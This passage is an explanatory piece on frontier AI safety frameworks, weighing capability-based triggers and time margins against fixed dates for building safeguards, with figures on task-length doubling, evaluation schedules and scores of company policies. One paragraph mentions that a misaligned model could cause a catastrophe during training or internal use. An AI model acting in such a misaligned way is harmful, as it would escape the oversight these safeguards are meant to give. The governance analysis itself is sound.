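The last row uses the recent rate on METR's tasks. A trigger at 44 seconds would be useless as a warning because almost any chatbot would set it off. Testing monthly would raise the trigger only to about two minutes, because most of the 42 months is spent building the safeguard. If the safeguard took three months to build instead of three years, the company could keep testing every six months and set the trigger at about seven hours. A margin can therefore replace a date for safeguards that a company can finish quickly. OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity, so a safeguard that takes three years to build would have been about 29 months late if work had begun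 at High.

The company also had to forecast a doubling time to choose its margin. This is easier than forecasting the year of AGI, because the company can measure the recent rate and needs that rate to hold only while it builds the safeguard. But if a company set its trigger at 3.5 hours and progress then became twice as fast, the margin would last 21 months instead of 42.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written to show how a company might follow the Code, reduces one part of the problem. It schedules quick tests at each doubling of "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, and after each later phase of training, so tests become more frequent when development speeds up. It also requires a full assessment of a company's most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These measures do not shorten the time needed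 to build a safeguard.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which no margin would help. The ability chosen as a warning sign might appear at the same time as the dangerous one, perhaps because one breakthrough produced both. A safeguard could then be ready only if someone had already begun work on it for another reason, such as a set date.

A company could still do without a date if it were willing to pause until the safeguard was ready. This would work best against misuse, since criminals can't use a model that is unreleased and secure. It would work less well against a misaligned model, which Barnett and Thiergart warn could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use. If the safeguard took three years to build, the pause could last three years too, and Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would stop alone for a significant time. Some companies' policies also have escape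 clauses for when a competitor goes ahead. At the July taskforce meeting, the EU's AI Office said companies should use these only in exceptional circumstances.

Outsiders would also need to know what a company will do when a model reaches the trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies and found commitments so vague that the companies' decisions were hard to predict. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%.

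Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They would still base security rules mainly on abilities AI has demonstrated, but would have governments prepare for the earlier plausible dates. A government that followed this advice would build its testing laboratories now and apply the strictest rules only when a model showed a dangerous ability.
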